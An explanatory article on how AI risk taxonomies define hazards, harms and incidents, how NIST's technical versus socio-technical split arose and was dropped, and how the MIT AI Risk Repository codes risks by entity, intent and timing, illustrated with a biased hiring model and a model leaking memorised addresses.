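# Technical and socio-technical categories in AI risk taxonomies, and their use in threat intelligence catalogues

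## What hazards, taxonomies and threat intelligence catalogues are

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of categories for the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm, with rules for assigning a risk or event to a category. Companies use taxonomies as checklists when they review a product, auditors use them to decide what to test, and researchers use them to count and compare risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database kept largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contains 1,725 risks extracted from 74 taxonomies. Some are faults in a model or its data, and others are effects on people once an organisation uses the model. Computer security teams keep separate catalogues of attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit, and some of these catalogues now cover attacks on AI.

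### One hiring model, six terms

Suppose a company trains a model to score job applications. The company's past hires came mostly from one group, and the model learns to give low scores to qualified applicants from another. Nobody has attacked the system, and the software runs as its makers intended.

The skewed scoring is a hazard, meaning a condition or event that could lead to harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter definition from system safety engineering, in which a hazard is a state where one or more of a system's observable properties, called attributes, are outside the safe range set by a criterion. For the hiring model, the attribute is how positive predictions are distributed across groups, the criterion might be equal rates for each group, and unequal rates signal the hazard. The hazard exists before any applicant is rejected, and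 harm occurs when someone is denied a job because of the skew. In practice, the criterion is the weak point. The paper reviewed 791 published measures of whether AI systems live up to ethical principles and found that many came with no guidance on where to set a meaningful threshold, so an engineer can measure the skew and still not know whether it is a hazard.

Harm is actual damage to people, groups, property, institutions or the environment, though definitions vary in how much they cover. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018), from a scholarly association, limits harm to physical or psychological injury or damage, and defines damage as the loss of something desirable. A lost job offer fits "damage" more easily than "injury". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation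 and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a broader definition. It includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Rejecting a job applicant for discriminatory reasons falls under breaches of rights. An arbitrary rejection that broke no law is harder to place, but it probably fits best under harm to property, which includes financial harm.

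An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The OECD's main distinction is between incidents and hazards. An event is an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms the OECD lists. It is an AI hazard if it could plausibly have led to one, so near misses count as hazards. For example, skew in a recruitment system's results is a hazard if a recruiter spots it in a trial run and cancels the launch, but an incident if it is discovered after a season of rejections. System safety engineers use "hazard" slightly differently. For them, a hazard is a stage on the way to harm and is still present when the harm occurs, whereas the OECD labels an event as either a hazard or an incident, depending on whether anyone was harmed.

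To illustrate the remaining security terms, suppose the company retrains its model every month on ratings that outside recruiters submit, and never checks them. The missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness that can lead to harm if someone exploits it. A recruiter who submits false ratings to make a rival agency's candidates score badly is a threat, a possible cause of harm. The harm is the same as before, with qualified applicants losing jobs. The recruiter's method is data poisoning, which the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* describes as injecting false training data to corrupt what a model learns.

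Official definitions differ on whether vulnerabilities and threats require an adversary. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability* from different publications. Several describe a weakness that a threat source could exploit "or trigger", which allows for accidents, so unrepresentative training data might qualify. Aven and colleagues define vulnerability as the degree to which a source of risk affects a system, rather than as a specific flaw. The US Department of Homeland Security's definition of "threat", as reproduced by FEMA, the US emergency management agency, includes natural occurrences such as floods. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a NIST publication, uses a narrower definition for computing, in which the potential damage must come through an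 information system, by way of unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. The poisoned model meets this definition, but the model that learned its skew from the company's own records does not, regardless of how many people it turns away.

"Risk" has caused the most trouble. The risk researcher Stan Kaplan, in a 1996 talk quoted in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the young Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the word. The committee worked for four years and gave up, recommending that each author define it and explain the choice. The society's current glossary contains seven definitions, the first being "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". Aven and colleagues keep these apart from the ways of measuring risk. One such measure multiplies three quantities:

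P(hazard) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × E[damage, given hazard and exposure]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the scores are skewed and a 10% chance that a given applicant belongs to the disfavoured group, and that an applicant in that group loses $5,000 on average if the scores are skewed. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 0.1 × $5,000, or $100 per applicant. Aven and colleagues warn against treating any such figure as the risk itself. The $100 average, for example, doesn't show that most applicants lose nothing.

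Slattery and colleagues adopted the society's first definition and applied it to the development or deployment of AI. This suits a broad collection, but the repository doesn't record likelihood or severity, so a risk's inclusion is not evidence that it is probable. Other frameworks include both. Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, divides frameworks into two groups. International standards in the ISO 31000 family define risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The EU's AI Act, like older product safety standards, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm includes interference with fundamental rights. A firm that uses AI in hiring might list a lawsuit and reputational damage under the first approach, but would have to list harm to applicants under the second.

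### What a taxonomy does, and how to test one

A taxonomy divides a body of knowledge into parts and defines how the parts relate. This is the definition in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998), an early attempt to organise reports of attacks on the internet. Howard and Longstaff wanted categories to be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful, but conceded that no real taxonomy will fully meet all six criteria. AI risk researchers mostly check whether the categories cover everything, whether they overlap, and whether different people apply them in the same way.

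Coverage is the easiest to test. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) sorts the AI risks that companies disclose in their annual reports into ten fixed categories. As a check, its researchers had a language model label 100 mentions in its own words, without seeing the categories. The labels fell into eight themes, and none suggested a missing category. However, four of the ten categories never came up in the sample, so the check provides no evidence about those. Coverage also depends on what the taxonomy is for. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compared 15 categories of risk from workplace AI agents with ten existing classifications. Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes, but strategic and operational failures inside the organisation were absent or only partly covered.

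Overlap is harder to remove. The same workplace study reports a very low mean similarity of 0.01 between its categories, but this measures shared vocabulary, and two categories with no words in common can still fit the same event. Slattery and colleagues accept overlap in their classification by domain of harm. AI-generated disinformation, for example, belongs under both misinformation and malicious use, so their coders picked the most relevant category. They observe that many taxonomies let categories overlap to gain coverage.

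To test consistency, at least two people classify the same items separately and compare results. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), two coders sorted 1,060 harmful impacts described in the news into 16 categories and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both coders were authors of the study, and people working only from the written definitions might agree less. A single reviewer coded each risk in the MIT repository, and Slattery and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether outsiders can apply the scheme reliably.

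### Flat lists, hierarchies and facets

In a flat list, all entries sit on one level and the catalogue records no relations between them:

- Unrepresentative training data
- Discriminatory rejection of applicants
- Data poisoning

Lists are popular because anyone can add an entry. But the first and third entries can each cause the second, and the list has no place to record this. Howard and Longstaff criticized a list of 24 attack terms then in circulation for the same reason. It included both viruses and logic bombs (hidden code that runs under set conditions), although a virus may contain a logic bomb, and real attackers combine several methods in one attack. A complete list would also be too long to use.

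A hierarchy places each entry under a broader one. The MIT repository's domains supply the top two levels here:

- Discrimination and toxicity
  - Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation
    - Hiring model scores one group's applicants too low

In a hierarchy, the counts at each level add up to the totals for the level above, and readers can stop at whatever level of detail is useful. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) uses a hierarchy for auditing, with 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. The drawback is that each entry can have only one parent. If the hierarchy divides risks by type of harm, a hiring model that was deliberately poisoned and one that was skewed by accident fall into the same category.

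A faceted scheme describes each item along several independent dimensions, or facets. The MIT repository has one of these as well, which classifies risks by entity, intent and timing:

- Entity: AI system
- Intent: unintentional
- Timing: after deployment

For the poisoned version, the first line changes to "human" and the second to "intentional". Facets also let a few terms describe many cases. Howard and Longstaff describe a 1984 scheme by Perry and Wallich that crossed six kinds of perpetrator with six kinds of effect, so 12 terms gave 36 combinations. They liked that it linked perpetrators to effects, but found the contents of the cells unintuitive.

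### Threat intelligence and the four kinds of catalogue

Threat intelligence is structured information that defenders share about adversaries, their methods and the traces they leave. Johnson and colleagues use the term only for threat information that someone has analysed or enriched to support a decision. The raw information includes indicators, which are technical traces such as the internet address of a suspicious server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. It also includes descriptions of how an attacker behaves, from broad tactics to more specific techniques and detailed procedures. In the hiring case, the address the false ratings came from would be an indicator, and sending them in small batches to avoid notice would be part of a technique.

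The users are mainly incident response teams, system administrators and security managers. An administrator can load a new indicator into a detection tool within minutes, and a security manager may use reports about attackers' habits when redesigning a network. Sharing is useful because attackers reuse their methods, often against one industry at a time, so one bank can block what another has detected. Organisations do much of this sharing through sector groups and software such as MISP, an open-source platform that, according to IBM's *What is threat intelligence?*, supports communities organised by location, industry and topic.

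Catalogues of AI risk and catalogues of threats can both appear as rows of titles with descriptions and tags, but a row stands for something different in each.

| Catalogue of | One entry stands for | Example | What the hiring case would contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible risks | Something that could go wrong, whether or not it has | MIT AI Risk Repository | Unfair discrimination, with no company named |
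| Past incidents | A reported event | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | The rejections, once the press covers them |
| Vulnerabilities | A weakness in a particular product | CVE, a public register of software flaws | The missing check, if other firms use the same software |
| Attack techniques | A method open to an adversary | MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI | Data poisoning |

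Even within one kind, entries do not always correspond to distinct risks or events. Slattery and colleagues extracted each risk as its source presented it, so a risk that thirty frameworks name can yield thirty entries. In the OECD's monitor, an entry is in effect a news story. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process in which language models read clusters of press articles and label each cluster an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Each cluster takes the most common label among its articles, so one that starts out as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Coverage that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate entry.

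Comparing the totals of two catalogues therefore reveals little. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers mention in model cards (the documentation published with a model) and those in the MIT repository with the harms in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports. To make the comparison fair, the study first had to put all three into common categories. A language model classified each incident description three times, and the study kept only the categories that came up at least twice.

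### Why shared vocabularies matter

Without common terms, people cannot tell whether they are discussing the same problem. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which in one framework means that a model may leak sensitive information from its training data and in another means freedom from government surveillance. An engineer might fix the first problem by changing the model, but the second is a matter for law and politics. Using several names for one risk also makes counts unreliable. When the language model in *The AI Risk Observatory* was free to invent its own labels, it produced 107 for 96 mentions, including both "AI fraud exposure" and "generative AI fraud risk". Agreement on a single vocabulary looks unlikely. The EU and the United States settled on 65 AI terms, but they left out those still under debate in their legislatures and stated that they were not aiming for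 complete harmonisation. Mapping between vocabularies is a more modest goal. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link their entry for leaks of personal information to seven outside frameworks and mark each link as exact, close or narrow, so that an auditor who tests for the leak once can see which requirements the result is relevant to.

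## How the line between technical and socio-technical risk is drawn

Many vocabularies for AI risk separate technical risks, which come from a property or fault of the model, data, software or hardware, from socio-technical risks, which arise when a system interacts with users, organisations and society. The line is hard to draw when, for example, a hiring model learns a bias from a company's past hiring decisions. The fault looks technical because an engineer can measure the skew in the model's scores with a short program, but it also has a social origin, and it harms applicants only when a recruiter acts on the scores.

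### NIST's three classes

NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a discussion paper, explicitly separated technical from socio-technical risk. NIST was preparing a voluntary framework for managing AI risk and had three official lists of requirements for trustworthy AI, from the OECD, the European Union and a US executive order. The lists overlapped but did not match, so NIST simplified them by sorting the sources of risk into three classes. The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released for comment in March 2022, kept the classes and their contents.

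| Class | What puts an item in it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical characteristics | Designers and developers control it directly, and standard tests can measure it | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience or security |
| Socio-technical characteristics | It depends on how people use, perceive or judge the system | Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety, managing bias |
| Guiding principles | It expresses a broad social value | Fairness, accountability, transparency |

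An item counted as technical if an automatic process could measure it with little human input. A program can compute how often the hiring model rejects qualified people, or how far its accuracy falls on applicants unlike those in its training data, and a designer can set a limit for either figure in the requirements. In principle such measures work the same way in hiring as in medicine, so NIST thought ordinary systems engineering could manage these risks.

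Socio-technical items need a person's judgement. Explainability concerns whether users can work out how a model behaves, and interpretability whether they can tell what an output means for their decision. A recruiter might know that a hiring model gives heavy weight to years of experience but not know whether a score of 62 is a reason to reject someone. The guiding principles are broader priorities that vary between societies, and experts have to translate them into requirements before an engineer can use them.

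The agency classified transparency and privacy inconsistently. The opening list in the 2021 paper puts transparency among perceptions of the system and privacy among the principles, but the detailed sections swap the two. The 2022 draft treats transparency as a guiding principle but also includes it in the definition of the socio-technical class.

The tests for whether an item is technical also had problems. In the 2021 paper, robustness depends partly on whether anyone applies a model "off label", to people or settings that its training data do not represent, and a designer cannot control what a customer does. The 2022 draft lists accuracy first among the technical items but calls the choice of an acceptable accuracy threshold "highly context-dependent". Socio-technical items are not always hard to measure either, since both documents note that psychometric questionnaires can readily show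 how differently people interpret an output. The remaining distinction is whether a person has to take part in the measurement, and that can change as methods improve.

### Why NIST dropped the classes

Dadfarnia, who works on evaluating industrial AI, raised this last problem in a comment on the 2022 draft, pointing out that researchers were already automating metrics for some of the socio-technical items. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), a group at the University of California, Berkeley, called the difference "not at all clear-cut". The draft had justified the socio-technical class by saying that people must choose the metrics and threshold values. Barrett and colleagues replied that people must do so for all three classes, which made all three socio-technical. They asked for at least a note saying this, and suggested that the categories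 might be "simply not helpful".

Other critics had practical doubts, including the Responsible AI Institute (RAII), which had been testing systems against similar criteria and found it hard to decide which criterion a test measured. It also disagreed that statistical tests belong to the technical class and process reviews to the socio-technical one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to sorting characteristics at all, because a list of a system's characteristics can obscure the specific risks it poses. The machine learning researcher Aleksander Madry, in *Comments on 1st Draft of the AI RMF*, praised the taxonomy but worried that a layperson would find the definitions too abstract.

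NIST's *AI RMF 2nd Draft* (August 2022) replaced the classes with a single list of seven characteristics. The sentence about human judgement, which had distinguished the socio-technical class in the March draft, now applies to all seven. NIST probably made the change in response to comments, since Barrett and colleagues had pressed this point. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) commended the agency for removing a "confusing split". In industry, Amazon Web Services similarly wanted the framework to state near the start that AI systems are "socio-technical in nature".

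NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that replaced the old taxonomy in the final framework of January 2023, describes all the characteristics as "socio-technical system attributes". Most of the old items remain but are paired differently. Accuracy and robustness now contribute to "valid and reliable", which is the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency form one characteristic that relates to all the others.

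According to the web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a revision is in progress, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These topics all concern effects on society, so the revision may reduce the framework's social content and leave its treatment of accuracy and security largely unchanged.

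### Layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, took a different approach at Google DeepMind. They sorted evaluations into three layers according to what the evaluator examines, and each layer takes in more of the surroundings than the one before:

- **Capability:** the AI system and its technical parts, such as training data, filters and outputs, usually in isolation
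- **Human interaction:** what happens when people use the system, including whether it works equally well for different groups and whether they rely on it too much
- **Systemic impact:** effects on the society, economy and natural environment around the system, some of which appear only at large scale

Misinformation is the main example. Capability tests, the first layer, can show how often a model produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them and whether the application labels them as synthetic, so the second layer needs studies of people. Effects on public trust also depend on institutions such as fact-checkers, which the first two layers don't examine.

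NIST's drafts gave each characteristic one class, but in Weidinger and colleagues' framework a single risk can pass through all three layers. A result in one layer is a clue to what evaluators may find in another, so a capability test is an early indicator of harm but never sufficient by itself. Weidinger and colleagues also accept that the boundaries are gradual. For instance, adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, probes the model's capabilities. But if researchers record how much effort the testers needed, it also shows how easily a malicious user could succeed. Society also influences the first layer, because the opinions of the people who label training data shape the model.

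Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI known to them and their reviewers up to October 2023. Most tested the capability layer, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. Coverage was narrow even for well-studied risks. Of 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, 60 covered only text, and 17% dealt with bias about occupation and binary gender. Weidinger and colleagues do not claim that the collection is complete, and it is now three years old, so it is better evidence of where early effort went than of current practice.

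### Taxonomies that start from social harm

A third approach starts with harm to people and traces it back to the system. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2022) defines harm as adverse lived experience that results from a system's operation in the world. Under this definition every harm is socio-technical, so there is no separate technical class. The researchers reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and grouped the harms they found into five types.

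| Type of harm | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Beliefs about social groups that reproduce unjust hierarchies | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women |
| Allocative | Unequal distribution of opportunities and resources | A ranking system puts men's résumés first |
| Quality-of-service | Worse performance for some groups | Speech recognition fails on some speakers' voices |
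| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people or communities | Online stalking |
| Social system | Greater inequality or instability in society | Wider economic inequality |

The types have sub-types, such as opportunity loss and economic loss under allocative harm. A qualified applicant whom the hiring model rejects suffers the first and probably the second. The authors accept that one case can involve several harms and warn against treating the types as strictly separate. About 80% of the articles in their material described more than one type of harm.

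Shelby and colleagues explain that they did not start from faults because taxonomies of failure, though useful to an engineer examining one technology, are often poor at predicting who will be hurt. Their own scheme has the reverse weakness. The company can learn from the label "opportunity loss" that applicants are losing jobs, but not whether to look at the data, the model or the recruiters.

Shelby and colleagues report strong agreement in the literature on the first three types. Their search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", so some of the agreement on those two may come from the search. They also acknowledge that academic papers leave out much of what community advocates know, and that the literature is largely Eurocentric. A 2024 collaborative taxonomy of AI, algorithmic and automation harms also starts from harm.

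### Work since 2025

Recent studies still use the old division to describe the field, even when they find it of little practical help. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* divides earlier research into technical work, on faults in the model such as biased training data, and socio-technical work, on large-scale effects such as the erosion of accountability. It argues that neither tells an employer what could go wrong when a particular agent takes on a particular task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which concerns disagreement among the people who label data for language models, adopts the three evaluation layers unchanged.

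*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) instead draws the line at the edge of a group of interacting agents. Technical risks, such as inefficiency or failure, usually come from unintended behaviour of the group. A second category covers behaviour that affects the systems and environment outside it. Because the group can include people as well as software, a "technical" failure may involve a person.

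*The Missing Variable* (2025) quantifies the distinction by adding a variable for socio-technical alignment to the usual expression of risk as likelihood and severity. The variable is meant to account for attributes such as complexity and interdependence, and assessors estimate it indirectly from the system's parts. The paper acknowledges that the traditional expression can already include these attributes implicitly, but argues that assessors may neglect anything without its own term. That is plausible, but with a separate term, an assessor who has already raised the likelihood of error because the screen confuses recruiters could count the same problem twice.

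*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) divides risks differently, with one taxonomy for AI ethics and another for AI safety. The ethics taxonomy includes unreliable benchmarks, which are a measurement problem, and the safety taxonomy includes AI-assisted coups, so ethics and safety do not correspond to social and technical risk.

Some taxonomies mix technical and socio-technical risks. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives its categories from Reddit comments, and they include errors in calling software tools and system outages as well as political propaganda and vendors' hype. It compares these categories with the MIT repository's domains of harm and finds that they cover some domains only partly and AI welfare not at all. A taxonomy based on users' complaints tends to best cover the problems users notice.

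### Bias, explainability and privacy

The schemes disagree most clearly on three items that have both a measurable part and a part that depends on people.

| Scheme | Bias | Explainability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2021 | Measurement bias technical, managing bias socio-technical | Socio-technical | Socio-technical in the detailed text, a principle in the opening list |
| NIST, March 2022 | Socio-technical | Socio-technical | Socio-technical |
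| NIST, 2023 | Socio-technical, paired with fairness | Socio-technical, paired with interpretability | Socio-technical |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Testable in all three layers | Not one of the six harm areas | Under information and safety harms |
| Shelby and colleagues | Spread over several types of harm | Not one of the five types | Partly under representational harms |
| RAII | Technical | Partly technical | Under consumer protection |

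Much of the disagreement about bias comes from the word's several meanings. NIST distinguishes three kinds, and the hiring model could have all of them. Systemic bias is in the company's past practice of hiring mostly from one group. Computational and statistical bias enters when the model learns from that unrepresentative sample. Human-cognitive bias appears when a recruiter trusts a low score because it confirms a hunch. RAII would put bias on the technical side and wanted more attention to data, which fits the second kind well but the third badly, since no change to the data will stop a recruiter from misreading a score. Correcting the statistics may also not be enough for fairness, because predictions can be balanced across demographic groups while the system remains unusable for people with some disabilities.

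Explainability raises two separate questions, whether an explanation is faithful to the model and whether the user understands it. The drafts emphasised the user's perception, and RAII objected that specific technical methods exist for finding which inputs drive an output. In its view, one of the biggest dangers is a general explanation that fails in particular cases. Suppose a summary lists experience as the main factor in the hiring scores, but for applicants with a career break the model relies mostly on the gap. The recruiter could understand the summary and still be wrong about those applicants. The harm-based taxonomies have no main category for this problem because they consider an unexplained score only in terms of the harm it causes.

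The classification of privacy is the least settled. NIST wrote in a draft that technical features can promote privacy and that assessors can identify processing likely to cause problems, but that the likelihood and severity of those problems vary between cultures and individuals. In notes on that draft, the consultancy Avanade argued that privacy is an outcome rather than a characteristic of a system, because people want a system to be secure and to respect their privacy. Weidinger and colleagues treat the leaking of private information as a harm, and capability tests can look for such information in training data. Shelby and colleagues describe how people lose control over what others record about them when software assigns them to a gender or ethnic group without their consent. A test for leaks would not find this harm, which can occur even if the data never leave the company.

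The three items can also conflict. To check whether the hiring model treats groups equally, the company has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and some applicants will consider that private. NIST recognised in 2021 that ensuring fairness may require violating privacy. Techniques that protect privacy can also reduce accuracy where data are sparse. An engineer who improves one "technical" figure may therefore be making a value judgement for someone else.

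### The system-safety objection and the reply

People who study accidents distrust the division mainly because of such interactions. Older safety engineering developed in industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions. Engineers listed the ways each component could fail and treated the combined list as an assessment of the whole system. Weidinger and colleagues, drawing on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, argue that this does not work where software and people interact with great freedom, because safety is then a property of the whole system and dangers can emerge even when no part has failed. The hiring model might meet its accuracy requirement, and the recruiters might follow a company policy of reading only the fifty highest-scoring applications. Together, the model and the policy could exclude nearly everyone from a group whose scores are slightly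 lower.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this reasoning to current AI. (AUC is a standard measure of how well a model separates two classes.) They argue that a system built from reliable or "responsibly designed" components can still be dangerous, and that analysts have to study the full socio-technical system. They draw lessons from earlier disasters that largely concern organisational matters, such as how people communicate about risk and whether anyone can trace a requirement to the person responsible for it. They want engineers to treat these matters as central to their job.

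No hazard is purely technical if the danger of any fault depends on where and how people use the system. A 5% error rate is a nuisance in a tool that suggests job advertisements but a serious problem in one that automatically rejects applicants. Even when use determines how dangerous a fault is, though, the fix can be limited to the faulty part. If a corrupted file causes the errors, someone can replace it without changing how the company works.

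Defenders of the division can build on this point, because different people can test and fix different things. The hiring model's vendor can rebalance the training data and compare error rates between groups before selling the product. The employer can observe and change how recruiters use the scores, which the vendor cannot see. It takes a regulator or researcher with data from across the industry to discover that many employers use the same model and that the same applicants are failing everywhere. These jobs correspond roughly to the three layers of evaluation, and even the final framework, which abandoned the classes, supports assigning them separately. NIST writes there that the treatment of each characteristic depends on a person's role, and that a developer may see it differently from the organisation deploying the system. NIST also makes the decision whether to use AI at all a joint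 responsibility, which people can easily neglect without some division of labour.

The reply justifies sorting tests and repairs. It is a much weaker case for sorting risks, because the skewed hiring model is one risk that at least three parties have to address. RAII feared that two categories would suggest two independent evaluations, and the early concentration on capability tests partly supports that fear. A vendor that classifies the skew as "technical" can pass its own test and consider the matter closed while the employer's cut-off score still excludes the same people.

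## Classifying a risk by entity, intent and timing

The Causal Taxonomy in the MIT AI Risk Repository classifies risks by entity (human or AI), intent and timing. The repository has no technical or socio-technical class. How a risk is classified depends heavily on how the source words it, even though entity, intent and timing look easier to determine than whether a skewed hiring model is a technical problem.

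### How the repository was built

The repository is a review of other people's taxonomies, so its contents depend on which documents the team found. Slattery and colleagues registered a protocol in April 2024 and searched the academic database Scopus and seven preprint servers. Their search terms combined AI with words for classification (framework, taxonomy, review) and danger (risk, harm, hazard). They excluded documents that were not in English or that covered a single sector, place or kind of risk. They also excluded documents that discuss sources of risk only in the abstract, such as "the sources of sociotechnical risk in AIs". They added this last rule, and the one about single kinds of risk, after registering the protocol. Excluding abstract discussions keeps the entries specific, but it probably also removed some writing on how organisations contribute to AI risk, which would have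 been useful for a taxonomy of causes.

Two of the researchers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, software that learns from a reviewer's decisions and moves the likeliest records to the front of the queue. They labelled 264 random records to start it off. They planned to stop once they had met four conditions:

- The software had turned up all four papers they already knew to be important.
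- They had screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records.
- They had screened more than 10% of all records.
- The last 50 records contained nothing relevant.

The team could not meet the first condition. Three of the known papers had appeared, but the fourth was several thousand places further down, which the team attributed to a bug. After they switched to a different model, each screener found the missing paper within two records. They noticed the failure only because they already knew the paper existed. An unfamiliar paper could have stayed at the bottom of the queue. As a partial safeguard, the team also checked the reference lists of the documents they included, looked at later papers that cited them, and asked the authors and other experts what was missing.

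Five of the researchers then copied each risk into a spreadsheet with its page number. The first public version, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents. The team did not repeat the search after that, but added documents that people recommended. It accepted 22 of the 44 recommended up to March 2025, and 9 of the 78 recommended between then and December 2025. These additions brought the totals to 74 documents and 1,725 risks, as reported in the article published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026.

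The counts on the team's website differ. The main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. This matches Version 4 of the database, which the initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced in December 2025. Its *About Us* page still gives the older figure of more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 sources. None of these pages gives a total later than Version 4. The initiative advises AI assistants to check the linked pages before quoting an exact count.

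### From eight pathways to three facets

Slattery and colleagues found that some existing frameworks explained how, when or why a risk arises, while others listed the resulting hazards and harms. Categories from one kind of framework did not fit into the other, so the team built two taxonomies, one for causes and one for domains of harm.

They used best-fit framework synthesis for both. In this method, researchers choose the most suitable existing scheme and try to code their data with it. They look for themes in whatever doesn't fit, revise the scheme, and repeat until it fits the data. This is faster than building categories from scratch, but the team acknowledges that the first scheme influences everything after it.

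For causes, they started from *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. Yampolskiy wanted to classify how an AI system might become dangerous, and crossed two times with four causes:

| When the AI becomes dangerous | On purpose | By mistake | Through the environment | Independently |
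|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Path A | Path C | Path E | Path G |
| After deployment | Path B | Path D | Path F | Path H |

Someone who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain is on Path B. An AI that becomes dangerous by repeatedly improving itself is on Path G or H.

"On purpose" combines a cause outside the system with an intention, so the team split Yampolskiy's causes into two variables, cause and intent. After coding a sample, three of the researchers replaced "cause" with "actor", because intent and timing can also be causes. They also moved "environment" from intent to actor, because coders had used it only when a risk had no actor. In the second round, two coders reduced every facet to two main levels and "Other".

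Four experts and potential users then reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" confuses agents with tools, just as a gun is not an actor when somebody shoots it, and the team changed the word to "entity". The change doesn't fully resolve the objection, because the definition still requires "a decision or action made by an AI system", which suits an autonomous agent better than a program that returns a score.

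### What each level means

Each risk has exactly one level on each facet, which allows 27 combinations. Coders classified each risk as its source presented it and tried not to infer what the writers meant.

| Facet | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | Choosing poor training data |
| Entity | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes it | Generating harmful content |
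| Entity | Other | Something else causes it, or the cause is ambiguous | A complex software toolchain that could introduce threats |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Programming an AI to deceive |
| Intent | Unintentional | It is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | Bias from incomplete training data |
| Intent | Other | The source leaves intent unclear, or allows for both | Infringing privacy through the collection or processing of data |
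| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | Coding errors that leave a model vulnerable |
| Timing | Post-deployment | It occurs after training and deployment | Misuse of a released model |
| Timing | Other | The source gives no clear time, or the risk occurs both before and after | Use of electricity, water and rare metals |

Yampolskiy did not define deployment. Slattery and colleagues took it to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using the product. A fault that shows up in a company's own testing is therefore pre-deployment, even if the model is finished.

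"Other" applies when a source is vague, when it states that a risk occurs at both stages, or, on the entity facet, when the cause is neither a human nor an AI. The team's first version had separate levels for "both" and "unclear", but the team merged them for simplicity in the second round of revision. As a result, the code alone doesn't show whether the source lacked information or the risk fits both levels. For example, 46% of the entries on environmental harm have "Other" for timing, but many of them may come from researchers who knew that both training and using a model consume electricity. The short definitions on the website mention only unclear timing and unclear intent, so a reader who relies on them could classify a two-stage risk under another level.

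### A worked example: memorised personal data

Suppose a language model memorises people's names and home addresses from its training data. After release, a user asks an innocent question and the model's answer includes a stranger's address.

The *entity* is AI if a source describes the model as leaking the address, and human if the source attributes the leak to developers who did not remove personal records from the training data.

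*Intent* is unintentional when an innocent question causes the leak, because neither the developers nor the user wanted the address to appear. If an attacker writes prompts to extract addresses, the entity becomes human and the intent becomes intentional.

*Timing* depends on which step a coder treats as the risk. It is pre-deployment if the coder chooses the origin, memorisation during training, and post-deployment if the coder chooses the harm, disclosure to a user. Slattery and colleagues define timing as the stage at which the source presents the risk as occurring, so the choice depends on the source's description. If the source describes both steps, the timing is coded as "Other" under their rule for risks with more than one level.

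| How a source might word the risk | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers fail to remove personal records before training | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
| The model memorises addresses during training | AI | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
| The model reveals an address to a user | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| The model memorises addresses in training and later reveals them | AI | Unintentional | Other |
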